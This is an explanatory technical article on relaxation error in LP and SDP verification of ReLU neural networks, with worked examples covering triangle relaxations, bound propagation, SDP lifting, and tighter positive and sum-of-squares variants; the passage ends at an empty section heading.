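# Relaxation error in LP and SDP verification of ReLU networks, and why minimising it is NP-hard

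## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network, and why use a relaxation?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a specified set. This is needed because a network that does well on ordinary test data can fail after a tiny change to its input. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier assign a different class to an image by changing the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Testing checks only one input at a time, so even if a thousand altered images are classified correctly, another may not be. A guarantee for the whole set therefore requires a mathematical argument.

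Exact arguments of this kind take a lot of computation, so most verifiers start by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler mathematical object that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. They then compute the relaxation's worst case, which can be worse than the network's own. The difference is the relaxation error. Two much-studied types of relaxation are linear programs (LPs) and semidefinite programs (SDPs). In *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2025) reduce the error of both by cutting the input set into parts. They also prove that choosing a small number of cuts to minimise the LP error is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no efficient method is likely to do it in every case.

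### The network and the safety question

A feedforward ReLU network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Layer k takes the output hₖ₋₁ of the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights Wₖ, adds a list of constants bₖ, and applies the ReLU to every entry:

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), starting from the input h₀ = x.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, and the input to its ReLU is the neuron's preactivation. Training has already set the weights, so the verifier works with a fixed function f. Anderson and colleagues put a ReLU in the last layer too, while *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) leaves that layer linear. With a single hidden layer, the two conventions lead to the same problem, because the last linear step can be included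 in the quantity that the verifier maximises.

The input set is usually a box around a nominal input x̄, such as a photograph. It contains every x whose coordinates are each within ε of the corresponding coordinate of x̄, so each pixel's value can change by up to ε independently of the others.

Anderson and colleagues call an output safe if it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which the verifier can check one at a time. A constant on the right-hand side can move into the network, so each check is whether the maximum of c·f(x) over all x in the input set is at most zero, where c is a fixed list of coefficients. This exact maximum is the *true value*, and the network is safe exactly when the true value for every inequality is at most zero.

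Classification fits this form. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let c have a 1 in the position of some rival class, a −1 in the position of the correct class, and zeros elsewhere. Then c·f(x) is the rival's score minus the correct class's score. If its maximum over the box is at most zero, the rival never outscores the correct class there. A ten-class problem needs nine such checks, one for each rival. A maximum of exactly zero permits a tie, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, rule out by requiring a strictly negative maximum. The standard form is also fairly general. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, note that any common verification query can be rewritten as the question of whether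 the output of a single-output network can exceed zero.

### A two-neuron example

Raghunathan and colleagues compare relaxations on a network small enough to solve by hand. With the size of the box set to 1, it has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The task is to maximise z₁ + z₂. Each ReLU is either on (positive preactivation) or off, which gives four cases.

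- If both are on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂, at most 2.
- If only the second is on, the sum is x₁ − x₂, again at most 2.
- If both are off, the sum is 0.

The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1, which attains the bound of 2, so the true value is 2. Either neuron can output 2, z₁ at (1, 1) and z₂ at (1, −1), but the other neuron then outputs 0. A method that handles the neurons separately will miss this trade-off.

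### Why the exact problem is hard to search, and what a relaxation does

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Maximising a linear function over a convex set is comparatively easy, because a point that no small move can improve is the best point overall. In the example, the ReLU makes the set of allowed combinations (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂) of inputs and neuron outputs non-convex. Both (1, 0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0, 0) are allowed, but their midpoint, (0, 0, ½, ½), is not, since the input (0, 0) makes both neurons output 0. A local search can therefore get stuck. At the input (−½, 0) both preactivations are −½, so every nearby input also gives a sum of 0, even though the input (1, 0) gives a sum of 2.

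A convex relaxation replaces the set of allowed combinations with a larger set that is convex. The larger set still contains everything the network can do, so the maximum over it is an upper bound on the true value. If that bound is at most zero, then so is the true value, and the verifier has *certified* the network on the entire input set. This makes the verifier sound, which Zhang and colleagues define as never declaring an unsafe network safe.

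When the objective is linear, optimising over the convex hull of the allowed combinations, the smallest convex set containing them, gives exactly the true value, so convexity alone does not cause the error. But the hull of a sizable network can't be expected to have a short description, so verifiers use a larger set that does.

For a deliberately crude relaxation of the two-neuron example, forget the inputs altogether and let z₁ and z₂ each take any value from 0 to 2. The allowed pairs now form a square, which is convex and contains every pair the network can produce. The maximum of z₁ + z₂ over the square is 4, so the relaxation error is 4 − 2 = 2. What this does to a verdict depends on the safety limit:

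| Output is safe if | Truth | Upper bound minus limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ ≤ 5 | safe | −1 | certified |
| z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5 | safe | 1.5 | unknown |
| z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 | unsafe | 3 | unknown |

In the second row, the network is safe but the verifier cannot prove it. The positive number comes from the point z₁ = z₂ = 2, which no input produces, so it is not evidence that the network is unsafe. A loose bound can prevent the verifier from reaching an answer, but it never produces a false certificate.

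*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete verifiers, which may return "unknown", from complete ones, which given enough time either prove the property or produce a genuine counterexample. Complete verifiers often run a fast incomplete method many times as a subroutine, so relaxation error increases their running time.

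The field's annual competition penalises wrong answers heavily but not missing ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for an incorrect result. It also notes that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, whereas actual networks run in floating point. Near the safety limit, rounding can flip a verdict. The 2026 rules therefore gave full points to a counterexample whose output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but did not count it against a tool that had proved the property. The theory of relaxation error assumes exact arithmetic.

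### Preactivation bounds and unstable neurons

The crude relaxation used only how large each neuron's output can get. Better relaxations also use the range of each neuron's preactivation. *Preactivation bounds* are two numbers l and u such that the neuron's preactivation lies between them for every input in the set. Such bounds are called valid, and they are also tight if some input attains l and some other or the same input attains u.

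Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds with the least computation. It maximises a weighted sum by setting each input with a positive weight to the top of its range and each input with a negative weight to the bottom, and it minimises the sum by doing the reverse. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and no constant term, over a box of size ε around x̄, this gives bounds of w·x̄ ± ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Both neurons in the example have preactivation bounds of −2 and 2. These are tight, as first-layer interval bounds always are, because the coordinates of a box vary independently.

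Deeper in the network, that independence no longer holds. Suppose a second layer contains a neuron whose preactivation is z₁ + z₂. Interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and returns bounds of 0 and 4, while the actual range is 0 to 2. The bounds are valid but loose, and each further layer can make them looser. Le and colleagues observe that interval bounds often become vacuous on deep networks, but Raghunathan and colleagues found them good enough to get useful certificates from an SDP on networks of up to four layers. Anderson and colleagues assume tight bounds for their theorems.

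The bounds determine which ReLUs need relaxing at all. A worked case in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) has four inputs u₁ to u₄, each between −1 and 1, and four neurons:

| Preactivation | Bounds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ½u₁ + u₂ | −1.5 to 1.5 | unstable |
| −½u₁ + u₃ | −1.5 to 1.5 | unstable |
| u₄ | −1 to 1 | unstable |
| u₂ + 2 | 1 to 3 | stable |

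The last neuron is always on, so its ReLU changes nothing and the verifier can replace the neuron's output with u₂ + 2 without error. A neuron whose upper bound is zero or less is also stable, and its output is always 0. Only *unstable* neurons, which have a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero, can introduce relaxation error.

Unstable neurons are also why solving the problem exactly can take so long. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that once every unstable neuron is fixed to one of its pieces, on or off, the network reduces to an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) and the remaining problem is convex. This is what happened in each of the four cases of the two-neuron example. But the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. Three give at most 8, and a hundred give up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these cases,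 but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

### Easy and hard problems

Complexity theory counts a problem as easy if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. A "yes" to the question "does this box contain an unsafe input?" can also be checked quickly, by running the network on the unsafe input.

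A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce a known NP-hard problem to it, not the other way around.

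NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. NP-hardness also does not establish that the running time must be fully exponential. Researchers have drawn conclusions of that sort from a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it.

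Polynomial-time algorithms exist for LPs and, up to any chosen small numerical error, for the SDPs that verifiers use. An LP maximises a linear function of finitely many unknowns, subject to finitely many linear equations and inequalities. In an SDP, the unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix M. The objective and constraints are again linear in those entries, but M must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. This condition amounts to infinitely many linear inequalities, one for each v, and gives SDPs their extra strength. SDPs take much more computation in practice because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the network's size.

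The LP relaxation encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle, and the SDP relaxation uses a matrix to represent the products of pairs of network variables. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so neither relaxation can be exact on every network unless P = NP.

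## How does the LP relaxation enclose a ReLU?

An LP can represent the weights, the constants and the box around the input exactly, so only the unstable ReLUs need relaxing. The relaxation replaces each one with three linear inequalities.

### The triangle

Take one unstable neuron with preactivation v, output z = max(0, v) and preactivation bounds l < 0 < u. On a plot with v across and z up, the ReLU's graph is a bent line. It runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then climbs to (u, u). A straight line between the two ends closes the bend into a triangle. That line has slope u/(u − l), so the triangle contains exactly the points with

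- z ≥ 0,
- z ≥ v,
- z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. The triangle is itself convex, and any convex set that contains the graph contains the three corners and therefore the whole triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that for any bounded activation function, the hull is the region between the greatest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it. For the ReLU, these are the ReLU itself and the straight line joining the graph's endpoints.

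For a given preactivation v, the triangle allows z to exceed the ReLU's output but not to fall below it. The maximum excess is zero at v = l, rises to −ul/(u − l) at v = 0, and falls back to zero at v = u. The triangle's area is −ul/2, because its horizontal side has length −l and the opposite vertex is at height u.

With bounds of −2 and 2, the greatest gap is 1 and the area is 2. Halving both bounds halves the gap and quarters the area. The position of the range matters as well as its width. Bounds of −0.1 and 3.9 are also 4 apart, but the greatest gap is less than 0.1. If l is 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ v and the triangle collapses onto the ReLU. Anderson and colleagues therefore replace a positive l, or a negative u, with 0 so that the same formula covers stable neurons.

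The same triangle comes out of a different route, through integer programming. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, start from a standard exact encoding, which gives each unstable neuron a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ ua, z ≤ v − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, these constraints force z = 0, and when a = 1, they force z = v. The LP relaxation lets a be any number from 0 to 1. As a increases, the limit ua rises and the limit v − l(1 − a) falls, so z is largest where the two are equal. This happens at a = (v − l)/(u − l), which gives the triangle's upper line again. For example, with bounds of −2 and 2 and a preactivation of 0, setting a = 1/2 allows an output of 1, although the actual ReLU outputs 0.

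The triangle relaxation dates from Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), where it speeds up an exact search. Later that year, in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter credited Ehlers with the relaxation but used it without the search, both to certify networks and to train ones that are easier to certify.

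### The LP for a whole network

To build the LP, treat the input x and every neuron's preactivation and output as unknowns. The constraints are then:

1. x lies in the input set.
2. Each layer's preactivations satisfy vₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ.
3. Each unstable neuron's preactivation and output lie in that neuron's triangle, and each stable neuron's output equals 0 or its preactivation, as appropriate.

The objective is c·h, where h is the last layer's output. The LP value can exceed the true value because the hidden outputs are now variables, so many values of h can satisfy the constraints for a fixed x, even though the network produces only one.

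In the two-neuron example, both neurons have bounds of −2 and 2, so their upper lines are

z₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and z₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2.

Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 + x₁, which is at most 3. The LP reaches 3 at the input (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, whereas the network gives z₁ = z₂ = 1 there. The true maximum is 2, so the relaxation error is 1. The LP bound is tighter than the crude relaxation's bound of 4, so it can now certify a safety limit of 3.5, but still not one of 2.5.

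### Two sources of error

The LP can be wrong by 1 even though each triangle is the smallest possible, because each triangle is the hull of one neuron's graph and depends on the input only through that neuron's preactivation. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that, for any fixed input, the values the LP allows for z₁ and z₂ are independent. At the input (½, ½), for instance, the preactivations are 1 and 0, and the LP allows any z₁ from 1 to 1.5 together with any z₂ from 0 to 1.

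However, the two preactivations constrain each other. Since v₁ + v₂ = 2x₁ and v₁ − v₂ = 2x₂, the reachable pairs (v₁, v₂) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The separate bounds describe a square with twice the area, including the corner (2, 2), which no input reaches. The two upper lines must be valid on the whole square. Both neurons would output 2 at that corner, so the lines must allow a sum of 4 there, which keeps their sum higher everywhere else too.

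The stronger inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ holds for points in the diamond. In the four cases of the example, z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and each of these is at most 1 + x₁ when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. This inequality lowers the bound to 2, so the entire error comes from losing the link between the neurons. Tighter relaxations use inequalities of this kind, which involve several inputs or neurons at once.

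Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, use "geometric loss" to mean the precision lost by enclosing the reachable preactivations in a larger, simpler set. This loss can be much greater when the input set is a ball instead of a box. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times for n = 784.

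Depth adds a second source of error. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.5), and the task is to maximise z₃. The true value is 0.5. The LP value depends on which preactivation bounds the verifier uses for the new neuron:

| Source of the bounds | l | u | Greatest gap | LP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.875 |
| LP over the first layer | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
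| Exact range | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the first layer's slack carries over to the new neuron. The LP can set z₁ + z₂ to 3, which makes the new preactivation 1.5, three times its actual maximum. With interval bounds, the new triangle is also wider than necessary, which adds another 0.375. In the last row, the tight bounds remove the error, because no point of a triangle has a preactivation above u. Tight bounds don't remove the error in general, since the first layer's bounds were tight from the start and its LP still had an error of 1.

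The excess from the first two layers would carry over into a third. Salman and colleagues list this recursion among the main causes of looseness and say it can be a particular problem in very deep networks.

Better preactivation bounds therefore help, but they take a lot of computation. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes the usual LP-based procedure, which solves two LPs per neuron, one for l and one for u. One of the networks that Liao and colleagues tested has 3,000 neurons, so it would need 6,000 LPs for each image. Salman and colleagues solved the LPs for every neuron in their experiments, which took more than 22 CPU-years in total on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

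### Bound propagation: two lines instead of three

Most fast verifiers use *linear bound propagation* instead of solving the LP. It keeps the triangle's upper line but replaces the two lower edges with a single bound, z ≥ αv, for some slope α between 0 and 1. This bound is valid because αv is at most v when v is positive and at most 0 when v is negative.

With only one line on each side, substitution can replace optimisation. To find an upper bound on c·h, the verifier works backwards from the output:

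1. Replace each neuron's output by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
2. Write the resulting preactivations in terms of the previous layer's outputs, using the weights, and collect the coefficients.
3. Repeat until only the input x remains.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the box, which interval arithmetic does exactly.

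In the two-neuron example both coefficients are positive, so the method uses both upper lines and gets 2 + x₁ ≤ 3, the same as the LP. The slope matters once a coefficient is negative. Suppose the task is to maximise z₁ − z₂ instead. The true value is 2, at the input (1, 1), and the LP value is also 2. Bound propagation gives

z₁ − z₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 − α(x₁ − x₂),

whose maximum over the box is 2 if α is at most ½, and 1 + 2α if it is larger. A verifier that picks α = 1 gets a bound of 3.

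Methods differ mainly in how they choose the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin makes it parallel to the upper line, with α = u/(u − l). CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), lets the slope vary from neuron to neuron and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. Standard implementations still set the slope by a fixed rule based on l and u, according to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026). DeepPoly uses a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines, as Le and colleagues explain. With bounds of −2 and 2, both slopes leave an area of 4, twice that of the triangle. The rule then can't distinguish between them, even though one choice gives a bound of 2 on z₁ − z₂ and the other a bound of 3, because it depends only on the shape of the relaxation and not on the quantity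 being bounded.

If both methods use the same preactivation bounds, no choice of slopes gives a tighter bound than the triangle LP. Every point in the triangle lies between the two lines, so each substitution in step 1 is valid at every feasible point of the LP. The final linear function is therefore at least c·h at all of these points, including the LP's optimum, so its maximum over the box is at least the LP value.

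However, the best slopes do reach the LP value. Wong and Kolter derived the LP's dual, a second optimisation problem in which every allowed solution gives a valid bound on the LP value. The dual has one free variable between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which Salman and colleagues identify with the slope of that neuron's lower line. Wong and Kolter fixed each variable at u/(u − l), the Fast-Lin slope, rather than optimising it, and got a bound from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

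In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) returned to optimising the slopes, using gradient descent on a GPU, in the method now known as α-CROWN. They point out that it can give a better bound than an LP solver. This is possible because the usual LP takes its preactivation bounds as fixed, while α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes behind those bounds and so shrink the triangles. An LP that gets all its preactivation bounds from earlier LPs of the same kind does at least as well as any such adjustment. Salman and colleagues call this limit a "convex relaxation barrier", and it applies to every method that relaxes a network one layer at a time.

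## How does the SDP relaxation enclose a ReLU layer?

The triangle LP loses accuracy because it bounds each neuron separately. The SDP relaxation preserves some of the relationships between neurons by adding unknowns for products of pairs of variables, such as x₁z₂. Raghunathan and colleagues introduced the version described here, which Zhang and colleagues call the canonical SDP.

### From a ReLU to a matrix

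The equation z = max(0, v) holds exactly when

- z ≥ 0,
- z ≥ v,
- z² = zv.

The third condition means z(z − v) = 0, so z is either 0 or v, and the first two conditions make it the larger of the two. The box constraint l ≤ x ≤ u also has a quadratic form, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. For the inputs of the two-neuron example, this is x² ≤ 1.

The next step is called lifting. Put the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs into one list, y = (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂), and let P be the 5 × 5 matrix of all products of two entries of y. Write P[x₁z₂] for the entry that holds x₁z₂, and P[x₁] for the one that holds 1 · x₁. Every constraint is now linear in the entries of P. For the first neuron, they are

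P[z₁] ≥ 0, P[z₁] ≥ P[x₁] + P[x₂], P[z₁²] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁].

The second neuron has the same constraints with x₂ replaced by −x₂. The box adds P[x₁²] ≤ 1 and P[x₂²] ≤ 1, and the top-left entry of P must be 1.

These constraints alone don't force P to be a table of products. P must also be positive semidefinite and have rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Anderson and colleagues point out that with both conditions, the problem is still the original one in a different notation. The SDP relaxation drops the rank condition, which is the only non-convex part. The solver then usually returns a matrix of rank above 1, but if the rank is 1, the matrix's first column lists an actual input and the network's outputs for that input, and the SDP value equals the true value.

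### Vectors in place of numbers

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some collection of vectors. The SDP therefore replaces each number in y with a vector. The number 1 becomes a unit vector e, and x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂ become X₁, X₂, Z₁ and Z₂. The value that the SDP assigns to x₁ is e·X₁, the signed length of X₁'s projection onto the line through e. The matrix has rank 1 exactly when all the vectors lie on that line.

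Now take one neuron, with preactivation vector V and output vector Z. The condition z² = zv becomes Z·(Z − V) = 0, so the triangle with corners 0, Z and V has a right angle at Z. The points with this property form a sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to V. The centre is V/2 and the radius is |V|/2, so the largest output that the sphere allows is

e·Z = (e·V + |V|)/2.

If V lies along e, its length is |v| and the formula gives (v + |v|)/2, which is ReLU(v). Otherwise the output can exceed ReLU(v) by (|V| − |v|)/2. The relaxation is therefore looser when preactivation vectors are much longer than their projections onto e, and any constraint that keeps the vectors short helps tighten it.

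The box constraints limit the lengths of the input vectors. In a deeper network, Raghunathan and colleagues put all layers into one matrix and limit the hidden vectors in the same way, using bounds from interval arithmetic. Without these limits on the hidden vectors, the SDP failed to certify more than 90% of their test images.

For a single neuron, the SDP can be looser than the triangle. Suppose that z = ReLU(x), x lies between −1 and 3, and we maximise z − ¾x. The true value and the LP value are both 0.75. The SDP allows an X with shadow ½ and length 2, so z can be 1.25, which gives a value of 0.875. The triangle's upper line is a linear constraint on entries of P, so a verifier can add it to the SDP to get a relaxation at least as tight as both the LP and the original SDP.

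### The two-neuron example

In the two-neuron example, the preactivation vectors are V₁ = X₁ + X₂ and V₂ = X₁ − X₂. Adding the largest outputs that the two spheres allow gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ e·X₁ + (|X₁ + X₂| + |X₁ − X₂|)/2,

where |X₁| and |X₂| are at most 1. If V₁ and V₂ could both have length 2, this would be x₁ + 2, the same bound as the LP's. But they are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides X₁ and X₂, so

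|V₁|² + |V₂|² = 2|X₁|² + 2|X₂|² ≤ 4.

Under this limit, the sum of the two lengths is largest when both are √2. Since e·X₁ is at most 1, the SDP value is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The SDP reaches this bound when X₁ = e and X₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The SDP's relaxation error is about 0.41, compared with 1 for the LP.

In coordinates, the solution is e = X₁ = (1, 0), X₂ = (0, 1), Z₁ = (1.21, 0.5) and Z₂ = (1.21, −0.5). These vectors span a plane, so the matrix has rank 2. Its entry for x₂ is 0 but its entry for x₂² is 1, which is impossible for an actual input.

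The same limit on total length matters more in large layers. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1, where each weight is randomly −1 or 1. They maximise the sum of the outputs. When every input is 0, each triangle allows an output of d/2, so the LP value is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP value is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the LP value grows at least as fast as d², while the SDP value grows no faster than d^1.5.

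### When is the SDP exact?

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies the related problem of finding the smallest distance an input x̂ must move for the network's output to come within ρ of a chosen target ẑ. A loose relaxation of this minimisation returns a distance that is too small.

For a single neuron with target 1, Zhang proves that the SDP is loose exactly when x̂ ≤ 0 and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1. When x̂ = −1, the SDP is therefore loose for ½ ≤ ρ < 1. If ρ = 0.4, the nearest suitable input is 0.6, at a distance of 1.6, and the SDP also returns 1.6. If ρ = 0.75, the true distance is 1.25 and the SDP returns about 1.15.

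For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves that the SDP relaxation is exact when ρ is small enough compared with the smallest entry of the target. The threshold depends on the weights and on how far the layer's preactivations at x̂ are from the target. This result is consistent with the error in the two-neuron example, which also has one hidden layer. A linear safety limit corresponds to letting ρ grow without bound while the target moves away, and Zhang finds the SDP generally loose in that limit.

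Additional layers make exactness much rarer. Zhang illustrates this with a network that applies the ReLU twice. It computes the same function as a single ReLU, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), but its SDP is different. With x̂ = −1, target 1 and ρ = 0.4, the SDP for one ReLU gives the exact value of 1.6, while the SDP for two gives about 1.43.

With one ReLU, the output vector Z must lie in a ball of radius ρ around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball points along e. With two ReLUs in sequence, Z is only an intermediate result, and it can be any vector from which the second sphere reaches the ball. These vectors fill a region bounded by a hyperboloid, and some that point well away from e are not much longer than the shortest one. For x̂ = −1, the SDP minimises the distance |Z| + cos θ, where θ is the angle between Z and e. Tilting Z by about 59° increases its length from 0.6 to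 0.92 but reduces the cosine from 1 to 0.52, so the distance falls from 1.6 to 1.44. In Zhang's tests on a convolutional network, the SDP was exact in every case for the first layer alone and in no case for two or more layers.

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which DeepSDP, a related method that encloses the network's set of outputs, is exact. The conditions cover a single neuron, one layer with an ellipsoidal input set, and one layer with a box input set if the weight matrix is diagonal. A diagonal matrix gives each neuron its own input, so there is no dependence between neurons for the relaxation to lose.

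### Requiring products to be non-negative

Splitting the vectors of the two-neuron solution into their coordinates shows what goes wrong when the rank exceeds 1. Each coordinate gives one list of values, and P is the sum of the two product tables:

| Coordinate | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | z₁(z₁ − v₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

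The last column should be zero in both rows. The SDP only requires the column to sum to zero, so a positive error in one row can cancel a negative one in the other.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) prevents this cancellation. It rewrites the problem in variables that are never negative on the actual network, such as z, z − v and the distances 1 − x and 1 + x from the sides of the box. It then requires P to be *completely positive*, meaning that P must split into lists with no negative entries. Each product z(z − v) is then at least zero in every list, and since these products sum to zero, each one must be zero. The formulation also constrains both the network's linear equations and their squares, which ensures that the equations hold in every list.

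Every list that contributes to P is therefore a scaled copy of an actual input and its outputs, and P describes a weighted average of actual inputs. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the relaxation error is zero. For instance, an equal mixture of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) also has x₂ = 0 and x₂² = 1 on average, but its outputs average 1 and 1, which sum to 2.

This exact problem is convex but not easy to solve, and Zhang and colleagues note that even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Their (DNN)² method uses the tractable substitute that needs the least computation, the *doubly non-negative* relaxation, which requires P to be positive semidefinite with no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix meets these conditions. According to Brown and colleagues, the converse holds for matrices up to 4 × 4, but not for larger ones in general.

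The SDP solution of the two-neuron example breaks the new rule. Neither z₁ − v₁ nor 1 + x₂ is ever negative on the network, but the solution gives their product as −0.29. Requiring this product and its mirror image, (z₂ − v₂)(1 − x₂), to be non-negative lowers the value to √10 − 1, or about 2.16. A direct calculation shows that adding the constraints on the remaining products does not lower it further, since a matrix with x₁ ≈ 0.90, x₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂ ≈ 1.08 satisfies them all.

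| Relaxation of the two-neuron example | Value | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle LP | 3 | 1 |
| SDP | 2.41 | 0.41 |
| Doubly non-negative | 2.16 | 0.16 |
| Completely positive | 2 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact on all but two of the small random networks they tested. The example shows that this relaxation can be inexact even with two neurons.

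### Sums of squares

Another way to strengthen the SDP starts from the proof that a bound is valid. In the two-neuron example, the following identity holds for every input and the outputs that the network gives there:

1 + √2 − z₁ − z₂ = (1 − x₁) + (√2/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²) + (1/√2)(z₁ − v₁/2 − 1/√2)² + (1/√2)(z₂ − v₂/2 − 1/√2)².

Multiplying out the right-hand side and using z² = zv for each neuron gives the left-hand side. No term on the right is negative on the box, so z₁ + z₂ is at most 1 + √2. This is a second proof of the SDP value, and it uses no vectors.

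A sum-of-squares relaxation searches for the smallest bound with a proof of this kind. The proof may use squares, squares multiplied by quantities that the constraints make non-negative, and any multiple of a quantity that the constraints make zero. This search is an SDP because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some positive semidefinite matrix represents it. The *order* of the relaxation limits the degree of the terms. Order 1 allows terms up to degree 2, as in the proof above, and order 2 allows terms up to degree 4. Higher orders give bounds at least as good, but the number of unknown coefficients grows quickly.

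*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* proves that order 2 is exact for some one-layer networks with a box as the input set. Each unstable neuron may share inputs with at most one other. Within such a pair, there are further conditions:

- The shared inputs must affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs must still be able to make its preactivation positive or negative.
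- The objective may depend on the pair's inputs only through the sums that the neurons themselves use.

The four-neuron case from the first section qualifies. Its first two neurons share only the input u₁, with weights of ½ and −½, and each also has its own input with weight 1, which can outweigh the shared one. The third neuron shares no input with another unstable neuron, and the fourth is stable.

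The two-neuron example does not qualify, because its neurons use two different combinations of the shared inputs and have no private inputs. An ordinary fully connected layer with three or more unstable neurons does not qualify either, because each of these neurons shares inputs with all the others. Exactness at a low order is therefore known only for networks much sparser than usual.

### Reducing the computation

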